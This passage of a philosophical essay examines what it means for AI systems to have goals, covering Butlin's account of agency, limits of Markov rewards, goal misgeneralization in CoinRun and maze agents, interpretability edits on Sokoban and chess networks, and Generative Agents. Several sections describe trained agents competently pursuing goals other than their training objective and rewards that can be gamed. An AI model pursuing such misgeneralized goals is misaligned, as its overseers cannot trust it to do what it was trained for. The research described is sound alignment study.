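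Butlin thinks these conditions are too easy to meet, and his counterexample is AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. For each training picture, AlexNet assigned probabilities to 1,000 categories, and the training program compared these with the correct label and adjusted the weights. AlexNet probably has a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas, and it has learned to answer "panda" because of that correlation. It therefore satisfies Dretske's conditions, yet it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. Butlin says it performs a function, as a heart does, without being an agent.

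AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which the feedback specifies the correct answer to each input, and the system's answer has no effect on which input comes next. A reinforcement learner in the maze isn't told that left is correct, and has to learn that an unrewarded action can lead to a room where more reward is available. Butlin uses this difference to define agency. An agent, for Butlin, is something whose behaviour comes from a learning process that is sensitive to *instrumental value*. Such a process must use information about which inputs follow which outputs, and it must have the function of promoting some form of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes.

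In Butlin's account, as in the theories of representation in the opening section, part of a system can get a function from a history of selection or learning. Goals need the more specific history that reinforcement learning provides. Goals belong to whole systems, because the whole system moves through an environment and collects reward.

The account does not require the system to represent where its actions lead. Butlin's example is Monte Carlo control, which plays many complete runs, averages the total reward that followed each action, and favours the actions with higher averages. It never records that the left door leads to s2, but where the door leads affects the totals, so Butlin thinks the process is sensitive enough to instrumental value. The same reasoning seems to apply to a policy network that learned from total rewards.

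Suppose we brick up s2, so that going left ends the run at once with a reward of 9. The learner would still store 9 and 2 for the doors in s1 and make the same choice. But this is now a bandit problem, where the agent's actions do not change the state it faces, and Butlin says that systems for solving such problems are generally not agents. The account therefore suggests that the learner loses its goal when we remove the second room, which is hard to believe.

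### Identical behaviour, different histories

In Butlin's view, a system that was an agent while it could learn is still one after its developers freeze it, because what makes an output an action is the process that led to it. A system with a frozen value table still goes left *because* going left used to lead to more reward. By the same reasoning, a reinforcement learner that starts by acting at random becomes an agent only gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does.

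Suppose we record the actions the table selects, "left" in s1 and "go" in s2, and use supervised learning to train a second system to select the same ones. Butlin says that this mimic is not an agent, even though it behaves identically. Instrumental value explains the mimic's behaviour only because it explains where the training data came from, and the mimic's own learning process did not respond to instrumental value.

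| System | After we cut the reward in s2 | Stores where the left door leads? | Has a goal, on Butlin's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value table, still learning | Goes left twice, then right | No | Yes |
| Value table, frozen | Goes left for ever | No | Yes |
| Supervised mimic of the table, frozen | Goes left for ever | No | No |
| Policy network, frozen | Goes left 99 times in 100 | No | Apparently yes |
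| Planner that learned its model | Goes right at once, if we tell it | Yes | Yes |
| Planner whose model a programmer typed in | Goes right at once, if we tell it | Yes | No |

The last row is the hardest to accept. Butlin denies that planning with a model supplied by a programmer is enough for agency, because it involves no learning and leaves the system with little autonomy. But a planner that learned its model and one that was given it could contain the same numbers and respond in the same way to every change we make, so knowing where the model came from would not help us predict what either would do next.

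Philosophers raise a version of this objection using a "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. Butlin accepts that the replica would not immediately be an agent, as defenders of historical theories of content usually do. He also argues against explaining agency by what happens inside a system at the moment it acts. Neither AlexNet nor DQN, a network that learned to play Atari games by reinforcement learning, does much reasoning before it responds, so it would be hard to distinguish them on a theory of that kind. This counts against such a theory only if one is already sure that DQN has goals and AlexNet does not.

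Copying raises a more practical difficulty. People usually use a copy of the trained weights, and copying, like supervised learning, doesn't depend on instrumental value. If the copy inherits its goal from the original, it isn't obvious why the mimic, which also behaves as it does because of the original's rewards, should not inherit one too. Butlin could reply that copying preserves the structure that reward shaped, much as an animal inherits the structure that selection shaped, while the mimic builds a new one. But then two systems with the same behaviour could differ in whether they have goals because of a detail of how engineers moved information from one to the other.

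History does provide a standard of success, which behaviour alone does not. When the frozen table keeps going left and collects nothing, Butlin can say that it is failing. Someone who described the policy network purely by its dispositions could say only that it goes left. But the standard is reward. Butlin explains what systems do by how it contributed to greater reward, so the account seems to leave little room for a trained system whose goal differs from its objective. In this sense, the woman whose parents rewarded the sound of her toothbrush would still be brushing for the stickers at thirty, even if she now cares only about how her teeth look in photographs.

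Butlin anticipates part of this complaint by saying that his account doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, or for an animal's behaviour to be goal-directed rather than habitual. His frozen table can therefore have a goal in his sense and a habit in the psychologist's sense. This removes the contradiction, but it means that anyone asking what a system would pursue in new circumstances needs a different notion of goal.

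### Forward search and acting for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) distinguishes several forms of agency. He holds that artificial reinforcement learners meet plausible conditions for the minimal form, and that those that search forward through a model can do something more, which "may reasonably be called action for reasons".

The maze suggests why forward search would matter. The learner with the value table goes left because reward followed when it went left before, but all it stores now is a value of 9 for going left. The planner has one entry for where the left door leads and another for what is there. It uses both to choose, and changing either one can change the choice. These entries play roughly the role that the author's belief about publication played in his decision to submit his article. They are considerations in favour of going left,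 and they also cause the planner to go left, which is what Donald Davidson required of a reason for which someone acts.

A critic could say that the planner just adds and compares numbers, and doesn't *take* the 10 as counting in favour of anything, as Stephen Darwall said of behaviour that is merely directed at a goal. Whether the 10 is still a reason for the planner depends on whether being a reason requires more than playing this part in the choice, which we can't tell from the maze example.

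The 2026 article *Agency as a functional kind* defines agency as the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's actions. On this definition, both planners are agents, regardless of who filled in their tables, but the value table and policy network of the maze are not. The definition fits the two planners much better than Butlin's account does, but it denies agency to most of the systems that engineers call agents.

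### Goals as representations that compose

Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, also look for goals inside the agent. They describe goals as representations with two characteristic properties, though they do not offer these as a strict definition. Goals control behaviour rationally, and they are compositional, meaning they combine with other representations in ways that affect behaviour systematically.

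Someone who wants to run the Boston Marathon and to avoid injury can combine the two aims by lengthening her practice runs gradually. If she then learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start stretching, although nobody has rewarded her for it. Abel and Ho call this ability to combine goals with knowledge of the world "perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior". By this standard, the planner in the maze does well, since it can combine its goal with the information that s2 is now empty, which a frozen value table cannot do.

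Behaviours can't be combined in the same way. Abel and Ho imagine a rat whose goal in one situation is to reach a big cheese and a small blue one, and in another to reach the big cheese and a small pink one. Suppose the blue cheese lies to the left of the direct path to the big cheese and the pink one to the right. If we average the rat's routes for the two goals, it walks straight to the big cheese and misses both small ones. To collect all three, it has to combine the goals first and then plan a route.

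Stored values have a similar problem. Suppose a woman can go to a café that will give her either tea or cake, but not both, or to a kiosk that sells weak tea with a biscuit. When she wants only tea, the café's tea is worth 10 and the kiosk's is worth 6. When she wants only cake, the café's cake is worth 10 and the kiosk's biscuit is worth 6. The café is one step further away, so with a discount of 0.9 its stored value is 9 in both cases. On a day when she wants both, adding the stored values gives 18 for the café and 12 for the kiosk. But she can have only one of them at the café, so going there is worth 9, and she should go to the kiosk. She would get this right if she added the *rewards* for each thing she could have and then planned again.

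This is a good reason to want goal representations, but it doesn't show that everything with a goal represents that goal. A system that never needs to combine its aims or learn new facts about how to achieve them could do without such representations. It also isn't always clear whose representation Abel and Ho mean. They say that in reinforcement learning a reward function represents the agent's goal. But in the usual set-up the reward function is part of the training program, and the value table and the policy network don't contain it, though the planner contains an estimate of it.

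### Reward as syntax

Abel and Ho borrow the distinction between syntax and semantics from linguistics. Syntax is the form of an expression and the rules for combining its parts, while semantics is what the expression means. "Rex chased the cat" and "The cat was chased by Rex" differ in syntax but describe the same event. They suggest that in reinforcement learning, rewards are syntax. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rules for adding, discounting and averaging rewards combine them into values, and the values rank policies. The meaning of the rewards is the preference among policies that this ranking expresses.

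So if we triple every reward in the maze, to 6 and 30, the better choice stays the same. But subtracting the same amount from every reward can change it. Suppose we subtract 8. The right door now gives −6. Going left gives −8, followed by 2 in the next room, for a total of −8 + 0.9 × 2 = −6.2. Going right is now better because the longer route incurs the penalty twice.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied which preferences rewards can express. In their setup, a designer, Alice, must convey a task to a learner, Bob, using only rewards. The rewards must be Markov, meaning they can depend on the current state and action but not on what happened earlier. In the simplest version, Alice divides Bob's possible policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones and looks for a reward function that gives every acceptable policy a higher value than any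 unacceptable one.

Some goals can't be expressed by scoring each outcome separately and adding up the points. Suppose a mother wants her son to eat fish exactly once a day, at lunch or at dinner, and gives him points at each meal for what is on his plate. Fish at lunch earns x points more than other food, and fish at dinner earns y points more. For fish at lunch only to score higher than fish at both meals, x must be greater than x + y, so y must be negative. For fish at dinner only to score higher than no fish at all, y must be positive. No values of x and y meet both conditions.

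Abel and colleagues give an abstract example with the same structure, in which Bob must take a different one of two actions in each of two states. Another of their examples is always moving in the same direction on a grid. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), explain why no Markov reward can make only the acceptable policies optimal in such tasks. With a Markov reward, each state has its own set of best actions, and any policy that always picks from these sets is optimal. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then so is zigzagging between them. For a similar reason, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy.

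Rewards sometimes capture part of a goal. If the mother only wants to stop her son from eating fish twice, she can take away a point for each helping. Eating it twice is then the worst option, as she intended, but eating none is the best, so a son who learned perfectly from her points would give up fish.

Such cases are fairly common in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies in each of a range of settings, typically with four states and three actions. In almost every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward function. The proportion of sets with a suitable reward function fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and Ho summarise the theorem as showing that every finite environment has an inexpressible set. The original theorem is only that some environments do, which is safer, since Alice can express any choice she likes in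 a maze with a single room and two doors.

The mother could also solve her problem by letting the points for dinner depend on what her son had for lunch. In the theory's terms, she would be including lunch in the state. Bowling and colleagues mention in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) that a simple way to construct richer states resolves one of the counterexamples. She could also keep two scores, one for fish and one for other food, and require at least one of each. Miura proved in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that rewards with several dimensions can pick out any set of deterministic policies, apart from degenerate cases.

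*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) suggests that minds normally work the way the mother's solution does. Standard reinforcement learning begins with a fixed set of states and assigns rewards to them. Amir and colleagues think that an agent's goals determine which states it distinguishes. A man who only wants to reach the park can treat all routes there as equivalent, but if he also wants coffee on the way, he has to distinguish the routes that pass his favourite café from those that don't. Similarly, the boy needs to remember at dinner what he ate at lunch only because of the rule about fish.

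Richer states do not remove every limit on what a reward can express. Abel and Ho report that Bowling and colleagues proved that a Markov reward can represent a preference only if the preference satisfies five axioms. One of them, completeness, requires the agent to rank any two outcomes or be indifferent between them. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan doubt that all goals allow this, and ask how anyone would measure a walk on the beach and eating breakfast on the same scale.

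All of these results concern what Alice can tell Bob. They count against the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising some reward. They do not limit what a trained system can represent. For example, a boy whose mother gave him points for eating fish could still form the aim of eating it exactly once.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

In the other direction, a single pattern of behaviour fits many reward functions. An observer who sees an agent in the maze go left and then take "go" could explain it in any of these ways:

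| Reward for left | Reward for "go" | Reward for right | What the agent would be after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | What is in the second room |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | Going left for its own sake |
| 0 | 0 | −1 | Avoiding the right-hand door |

Going left scores higher in each case, by 9 to 2, 3 to 2 and 0 to −1. Researchers who try to infer rewards from behaviour, a method known as inverse reinforcement learning, can therefore often identify only a class of equivalent reward functions.

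Some rewards are even harder to tell apart because they rank all policies the same way. Abel and Ho discuss a 1999 result by Andrew Ng and colleagues about shaping, the practice of adding intermediate rewards to help a learner. A runner who wants to finish a marathon in under four hours might reward herself for beating yesterday's time. With only this extra reward, she can collect it repeatedly by slowing down one day and speeding up the next. To prevent this, she also has to penalise herself for slipping back. In general, the extra rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged if each is a difference between the "potentials" of the states before and after a step.

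In the maze, s2 could have a potential of 5 and every other state a potential of 0. The agent would then get an extra 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for entering s2 and lose 5 on leaving it. Going left would still be worth 4.5 + 0.9 × (10 − 5) = 9. On Abel and Ho's view, the original and shaped rewards mean the same thing.

Two planners that stored these two sets of rewards would still respond differently if we edited them. If we set the entry for "go" to 0 in both, the original planner goes right, because 2 is more than 0. The shaped planner goes left, because it still expects 4.5 for entering the room. Before the edit, both planners rank every policy in the maze the same way. Whether they have the same goal therefore depends on whether we define a goal by the preferences it expresses or by how the planner responds when we edit its rewards.

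Planners that act alike in one environment can act differently in another. Suppose we swap the contents of the two rooms and tell the three planners in the table. The planner whose goal was the contents of the second room will now go right, while the other two will still go left. If we then add a third door with nothing behind it, the planner that values going left will still go left, and the one that was only avoiding the right-hand door will be indifferent between the left door and the new one.

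This works because planners use their stored rewards to choose actions. An agent with a frozen value table would go left in all of these mazes, whichever of the three reward functions it was trained on. Someone who knew its training history could say which one that was, but no experiment on the frozen table would reveal which of the three outcomes was its goal.

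## Networks trained on coins, mazes and box puzzles

We could tell the three planners in the last maze apart because each kept its rewards in a table that we could read and edit. A game-playing network has millions of unlabelled weights. Researchers first investigated what such networks pursue by rearranging the games, and more recently by reading and editing the networks' internal activity during play.

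### The coin at the end of the level

Goal misgeneralization happens when a trained agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their best-known agent played CoinRun, a platform game in which it started at the left of a level and had to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. It received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and no reward for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agent still dodged the enemies but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

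An agent that runs through a level will sometimes hit the coin by accident, so its success rate means little without a comparison. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on the standard levels picked up the coin in 59.13 per cent of the test levels, and a baseline agent did so in 55.50 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was skilled at avoiding monsters and lava.

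Slightly more varied training largely removes the problem. Langosco and colleagues' agents did much better when 2 per cent of the training levels had the coin in a random place. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level went to coins anywhere.

Other games produced similar failures. In a maze game, an agent controlling a mouse had always found cheese in the top right corner during training, and it still went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, each of which required a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It occasionally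 spent the rest of a game trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which was displayed in a corner of the screen.

A follow-up, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), proves that misgeneralization remains possible when training approximately maximises expected reward, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. Regret is the gap between the reward an agent earned and the most it could have earned. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in one level in a thousand. An agent that always runs to the wall loses almost nothing on average, so training for expected reward does little to correct it, but its regret in that one level is large. In experiments on grid worlds, regret-based training was more robust than ordinary training on randomised levels, though it did not always find the policy with the least regret.

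### A wrong goal or a habit?

The CoinRun agent may have the goal of reaching the far end of the level, or it may only have a habit of running right and jumping over whatever is in the way. In these levels, the two lead to almost the same behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues ruled out one possible goal, reaching the end wall. They made the wall permeable, so that an agent trying to reach it could stop there while an agent trying to go right could continue. Their agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. But we would expect the same result whether the agent had a goal of going right or only a habit of doing so.

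Training the agent also produced a critic, which estimates future reward and guides the training of the part that chooses actions. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. In levels with a permeable wall, the estimate peaked just before the agent reached the wall, but the agent kept running. So even a researcher with access to the critic's estimates would have predicted the wrong stopping place.

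Psychologists would settle this for a rat by devaluing the outcome. But the CoinRun network's weights are frozen and it receives no reward during the test, so it cannot learn that the end of the level has become worthless.

Langosco and colleagues' formal definition of goal misgeneralization does not solve this problem. It compares two explanations of an agent's path, one in which the agent is trying to maximise some reward and one in which it is a device with a fixed response to each situation. In a small grid world, the comparison gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy that went to the goal's old location was an agent, and 0.07 for a policy that got stuck when its starting point moved. The comparison therefore distinguishes competent failures from incompetent ones, but a network with a stored reaction for every square could take exactly the same path to the old location as a network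 that represented that location.

### Changing what a network registers and changing what it seeks

Suppose a man is going to the fridge for cheese. His flatmate can send him to the cellar by telling him the cheese is there or, if they keep wine there, by making him want wine instead. He goes to the cellar in both cases, but the first method changes a belief and the second changes a desire. If she then carries the cheese past him into the pantry, he will follow it only if he still wants cheese.

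Edits to a network's activity can differ in the same way. After a belief-like edit, the network behaves as if the world were different. After a desire-like edit, it seeks something else in the same world. A goal representation in the directive sense requires the second, so it helps to ask three questions about any state that researchers find inside a network:

1. Can we decode the information? A probe should be able to read it from the network's activity, and do so better than a similar probe that sees only the screen.
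2. Does the network use it? Changing the activity should change behaviour in the way the supposed content predicts, and random changes of the same size should not.
3. Does it set the target? Changing it should change what the network seeks without changing what the network registers about where things are.

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026) describes a system for modelling other agents' minds. The paper accepts that the system represents beliefs and desires separately only if it attributes the right goal to an agent and edits to each representation change the predicted goal coherently and selectively.

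### The maze network's cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined the internal workings of one of Langosco and colleagues' maze agents. During training, the cheese had always been somewhere in the 5 × 5 squares at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

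The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activity that roughly maps onto the maze. Mini and colleagues looked at pictures of this activity and found 11 channels that were active where the cheese was. They then replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze and checked whether the network's preferred move changed at the square where the routes to the cheese and the corner divide. Across 200 mazes, the preferred move changed in 40 per cent of cases when the other maze had the cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

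As a control, they did the same with 11 randomly chosen channels. For both sets of channels, they averaged the change in the network's action probabilities over all the open squares of 30 mazes. For the cheese channels, the average change was 0.88 per cent when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes and 1.26 per cent when its place was random. For the random channels, it was 0.60 and 0.54 per cent, so placing the cheese randomly did not increase the change. All these averages are small, perhaps because the cheese matters at only a few squares.

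Setting just one activation out of 32,768, at a single point in channel 55, to a high value often made the agent walk to the corresponding part of the maze and ignore the real cheese. Mini and colleagues measured this by the probability of taking the correct step, averaged geometrically along the direct path to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes the average was 0.647 when they edited the single channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-step probabilities, so an agent with a 0.695 chance of taking each step correctly would complete a ten-step path without a mistake less than 3 per cent of the time. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network probably has other ways of tracking cheese.

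Mini and colleagues call the channels "goal representations", and the channels do represent where the goal is. But the network goes to the edited square just as the man goes to the cellar after hearing that the cheese is there, and nothing suggests that the network has stopped seeking cheese. In Shea's terms, the channels are descriptive, like the toy machine's record of where its power source is.

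Another of their edits seems to have removed information about where the cheese was, rather than the network's desire for it. They subtracted the network's activity in a maze without cheese from its activity in the same maze with cheese, and called the difference the cheese vector. When they subtracted this vector from the network's activity during play, the network became much less likely to go for the cheese. The result was often the same as hiding the cheese, and a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. A loss of desire would have affected the network wherever the cheese was. Adding the vector did not make the network more likely to go for the cheese, which also makes sense if the vector carries the information that there is cheese at a certain spot.

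The best candidate for a desire-like edit is their top-right vector. They made it by altering a maze so that its open squares reached further into the corner, and again taking the difference in activity. Adding this vector drew the network towards the corner, and a vector from one maze often worked in others. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network tracks the "priority" of going to the corner and that the vector raises it. But the vector could instead carry the information that a path to the corner exists. It would then work in many mazes because the corner, unlike the cheese, is always in the same place. Subtracting the vector did not make the network less likely to go to the corner, which is hard to explain if the vector only measures priority.

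### Plans for pushing boxes

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets but cannot pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned to play Sokoban on an 8 × 8 board with four boxes. Its designers gave it no model of the game, so it is usually classified as model-free, like the value table in the two-room maze.

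Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if it ever did, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Their smallest probes used only the network's activity for that one square, and they did far better than probes given the board itself. The predicted directions usually joined up into routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, the routes predicted what it would do more accurately, as one would expect if it was using the time to plan.

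To test whether the network used these routes, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probes' own directions to the network's activity, marking the short route as "never" and the start of the long route with an arrow. The edit counted as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they also used vectors of similar size from untrained probes. They tried each edit on 200 levels, at each of the network's three layers:

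| Edit | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route, trained probe | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Agent's own route, random probe | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box, trained probe | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Route of a box, random probe | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random probes varied widely, and some apparently pushed the agent off the short route just by disturbing it. The trained probes still did much better on average, which is good evidence that the network acts on its plans.

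The plans are not goals, though, because the boxes still end up on the targets after a successful edit. Similarly, a woman who decides to cycle to work by the canal instead of the high street changes her intention but still wants to get to work. An edit that changed the network's goal might make it push boxes onto ordinary squares while it still registered where the targets were.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plans of a separately trained network of the same design without a probe. Certain channels, called path channels, are active on a square when the agent or a box is going to leave it in a particular direction. When the researchers erased what 59 of these channels had carried over from earlier moves and let the network recompute them from the current board, the share of levels it solved fell by 57.6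 per cent. Doing the same to the 37 other channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. To check whether the number of channels explained the difference, they also tried random sets of 37 path channels, which reduced it by 41.3 per cent.

Editing the channels for box movement made the agent take a chosen alternative action 86.3 per cent of the time, compared with 82.5 per cent for edits based on probes. For the agent's own movement, the figures were 53.2 and 20.7 per cent. Both scores are lower because these channels matter only when the agent is not pushing a box. Taufeeque and colleagues argue that probes also pick up channels that correlate with the plan but have no causal effect, which is a reason not to rely on decoding alone.

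They also worked out much of how the network builds a plan. Some of its weights start path segments at boxes and targets, and others extend each segment about a square at a time until it meets another segment or an obstacle. When a segment reaches an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along the path, so that a different path can take over. When two paths compete, the more active one suppresses the other.

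The training reward included a penalty of 0.1 for each step, and the network usually takes short routes. But Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that its path activity gets weaker as a route gets longer. The network favors short routes because their segments meet sooner. Its preference for them is therefore tacit, like the chess program's tendency to bring its queen out early. Someone who knew only that the network prefers short routes would not expect exceptions, but Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to make it choose the longer of two paths.

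They conclude that the network is a learned optimizer of the kind that Hubinger and colleagues defined in 2019. It does seem to construct and compare plans, but the definition also requires an explicitly represented objective. The network has channels that mark where the targets are, but it brings boxes there because its weights start paths at the targets. On Cummins's view, the network executes those weights without representing what they achieve.

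### Looking ahead in chess and foraging

The network inside the chess engine Leela Chess Zero can suggest a move without running a search program. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that it still represents later moves in the line it is about to play. They chose tactical puzzles that have a single best line and are hard to judge without looking ahead. They then replaced the network's activity on particular squares with activity from another position. This had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of move when those squares were the destinations of future moves. They found further causal evidence by disabling some of the components that carry information between squares.

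Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play, so they could not say whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how far it looks depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner and colleagues' analyses on "forgotten" puzzles to see whether look-ahead had failed or something else had overridden it. It concluded that learned priors can override look-ahead. A network may therefore find a good line by looking ahead and still play a more habitual move, somewhat as a rat's lever-pressing may be partly goal-directed and partly habitual.

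None of these experiments tried to change what the network plays for. Finding the moves of a winning line inside it does not show that it also contains a representation of winning. Researchers could look for such a representation by searching for an edit that makes the network use the same look-ahead to lose.

The evidence from foraging is weaker. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) trained agents to survive on a 96 × 96 grid with cows to eat, lakes to drink from and predators to avoid. The agents saw only a small area around themselves and earned reward for keeping their health, food, water and energy above half. They explored each new world in widening loops and later returned directly to places where they had found food, but tended to avoid those where they had met many predators.

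Simmons-Edler and colleagues fitted a simple linear decoder to the network's memory state and found that it could predict the agent's position 50 to 100 steps ahead. They trained the decoder on the first three quarters of each episode and tested it on the rest, comparing it with a guess based on how far agents typically move. They take the result as evidence of planning, but an agent's current position can help predict its later position even if the agent isn't planning.

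The decoding also depended on training the network to report its own position, in addition to the usual reward. Without this extra task, the decoder did no better than chance. Agents trained without it also did worse in large worlds, which suggests that knowing their position was useful to them. However, removing a training task produces a different network, so it cannot show how the original network uses a particular state. To show that, the researchers would have to edit the state and see whether the agent went somewhere else.

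| What researchers found | Can we decode it? | Does the network use it? | Does it set the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the cheese (maze) | Yes, by eye | Yes | No, edits act like moving or hiding the cheese |
| Top-right vector (maze) | Not tested separately | Yes when added, no when subtracted | Possibly |
| Planned routes (Sokoban) | Yes | Yes | No, the agent still solves the level |
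| Future moves (chess) | Yes | Yes, in selected puzzles | Not tested |
| Future position (foraging) | Yes, with the extra training task | Not tested | Not tested |

A system can pass the third test. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, designers give the agent a description of its target as an input, so they can change the target by changing the description. But even in these agents, an edit can change behavior without changing the goal. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports that an agent avoided a room after the researchers made its representation of the room the exact negative of its representation of the goal. This edit changed how the agent represented the room but not its goal. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) tests whether edits can redirect a language model to a different sub-goal.

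*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that looking inside a system may never settle whether it has a goal. Different systems can pursue cheese through very different mechanisms, and the environment may partly define the goal, so a mouse can be directed towards the goal without representing all of it. This is a fair objection to anyone who treats a failed probe as proof that there is no goal. But it doesn't address the narrower question of whether some state in the network sets the target, which matters for predicting what the system will do.

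### Predicting behaviour in new situations

If a network contained a goal representation that passed all three tests, we could read the target, compare it with the training objective, and ask how an agent with the network's abilities would reach it in a new situation. We would expect the network to find another route if we blocked the old one, and to be good at reaching the target even if it were the wrong one. Without such a representation, we have to find out which features trigger which behaviour, and expect the behaviour to continue when those features no longer accompany the outcome.

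Mini and colleagues' maze network shows that representing an outcome's location is not enough for the first method. In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose, it went to the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time, so always predicting "cheese" would have been right that often. A simple statistical model with three distances as inputs was right 82.4 per cent of the time. One input, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, helped to predict the choice even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps. An agent that simply wanted to reach the cheese quickly would care about the number of steps, not about how close the cheese was through a wall. The network seems to be drawn to cheese that is nearby, even when the path to it is long.

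The second method can also work well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 maze agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape and then, in most cases, a second object. They then had each agent choose between two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set of 24, some of which had colours or shapes the agent had never seen. They gave each object a score for each agent and predicted that the agent would choose the object with the higher score. These predictions were correct for 89.73 per cent of held-out pairs, even though nothing in training required an agent's choices to be consistent with one another.

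Agents often continued to favour features of the first object after training on the second. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and training raises the values of the rewarded object's features until the total is high enough. Suppose training stops at a total of 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent that first learns to reach black crosses assigns a value of 2 each to black and crosses. If it then trains on red crosses, the total starts at 2 and needs to rise by only 2, so crosses rise to 3 and red to 1. An agent trained only on red crosses would assign 2 to red. The first agent should therefore favour red less than the second, as Brown and Young found.

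Their full model, which also allows some features to be easier to learn than others, uses 57 fitted numbers to predict the choices of 298 agents. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the choices of agents with two. A version that used only the last stage did worse, but one that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model. These values are part of the researchers' description of the agents. An agent can choose as if it had scored every object without storing any scores, so the model's success is not evidence that the agents represent a goal.

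It is also unclear how far such predictions carry over from one game to another. Brown and Young's agents tended to generalise by shape more than by colour. But when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Both teams used convolutional networks and the same training algorithm.

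## Language agents whose goals are written in the prompt

A large language model is a network trained to continue text. A language agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop, with a memory, some way of acting and usually a goal that its designers wrote in English. The represented goal is therefore easy to find, whereas researchers had to search the activity of the game-playing networks for a state that set the target, and most of what they found did something else. It is harder to say whether a language agent's goal is a desire.

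### The party planner

Park and colleagues described the best-known language agents in "Generative Agents" (2023). Their 25 characters live in Smallville, a simulated town that they observe and act on through text. As Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, explain, each character starts with a short biography that gives its occupation, relationships and goals. A program then repeats four steps:

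1. It gathers the character's biography, goals, recent observations and relevant memories.
2. It puts these into a prompt and asks the language model, a version of GPT-3.5, what the character should do next.
3. It carries out the answer in the town.
4. It adds what the character then observes to the character's memory, as new sentences.

The memory soon holds more than a prompt can usefully include, so the model also rates how important each entry is. The program periodically has the model draw general conclusions from the memories and, every day, write a plan. It adds the conclusions and plans to the memory.

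One character's goal was to plan a Valentine's Day party. It invited other residents, asked them what they wanted to do there, and adapted its plans to their suggestions.

The sentence that states this goal does well on the three tests from the previous section. We can read it without a probe, and the model receives it in the prompt. If we replaced the party with a chess tournament, we would expect the character to start looking for chess players while its records of who lives in the town stayed the same, which would make this a desire-like edit. If we instead changed its memory to say that a neighbour had moved away, it would only cross that neighbour off the guest list.

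Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, proposes a stricter condition. A directive state represents an outcome only if it helps bring about that outcome in a way that does not depend on any particular behaviour. The sentence about the party seems to meet this condition too, since it leads the character to invite one neighbour and ask another for ideas.

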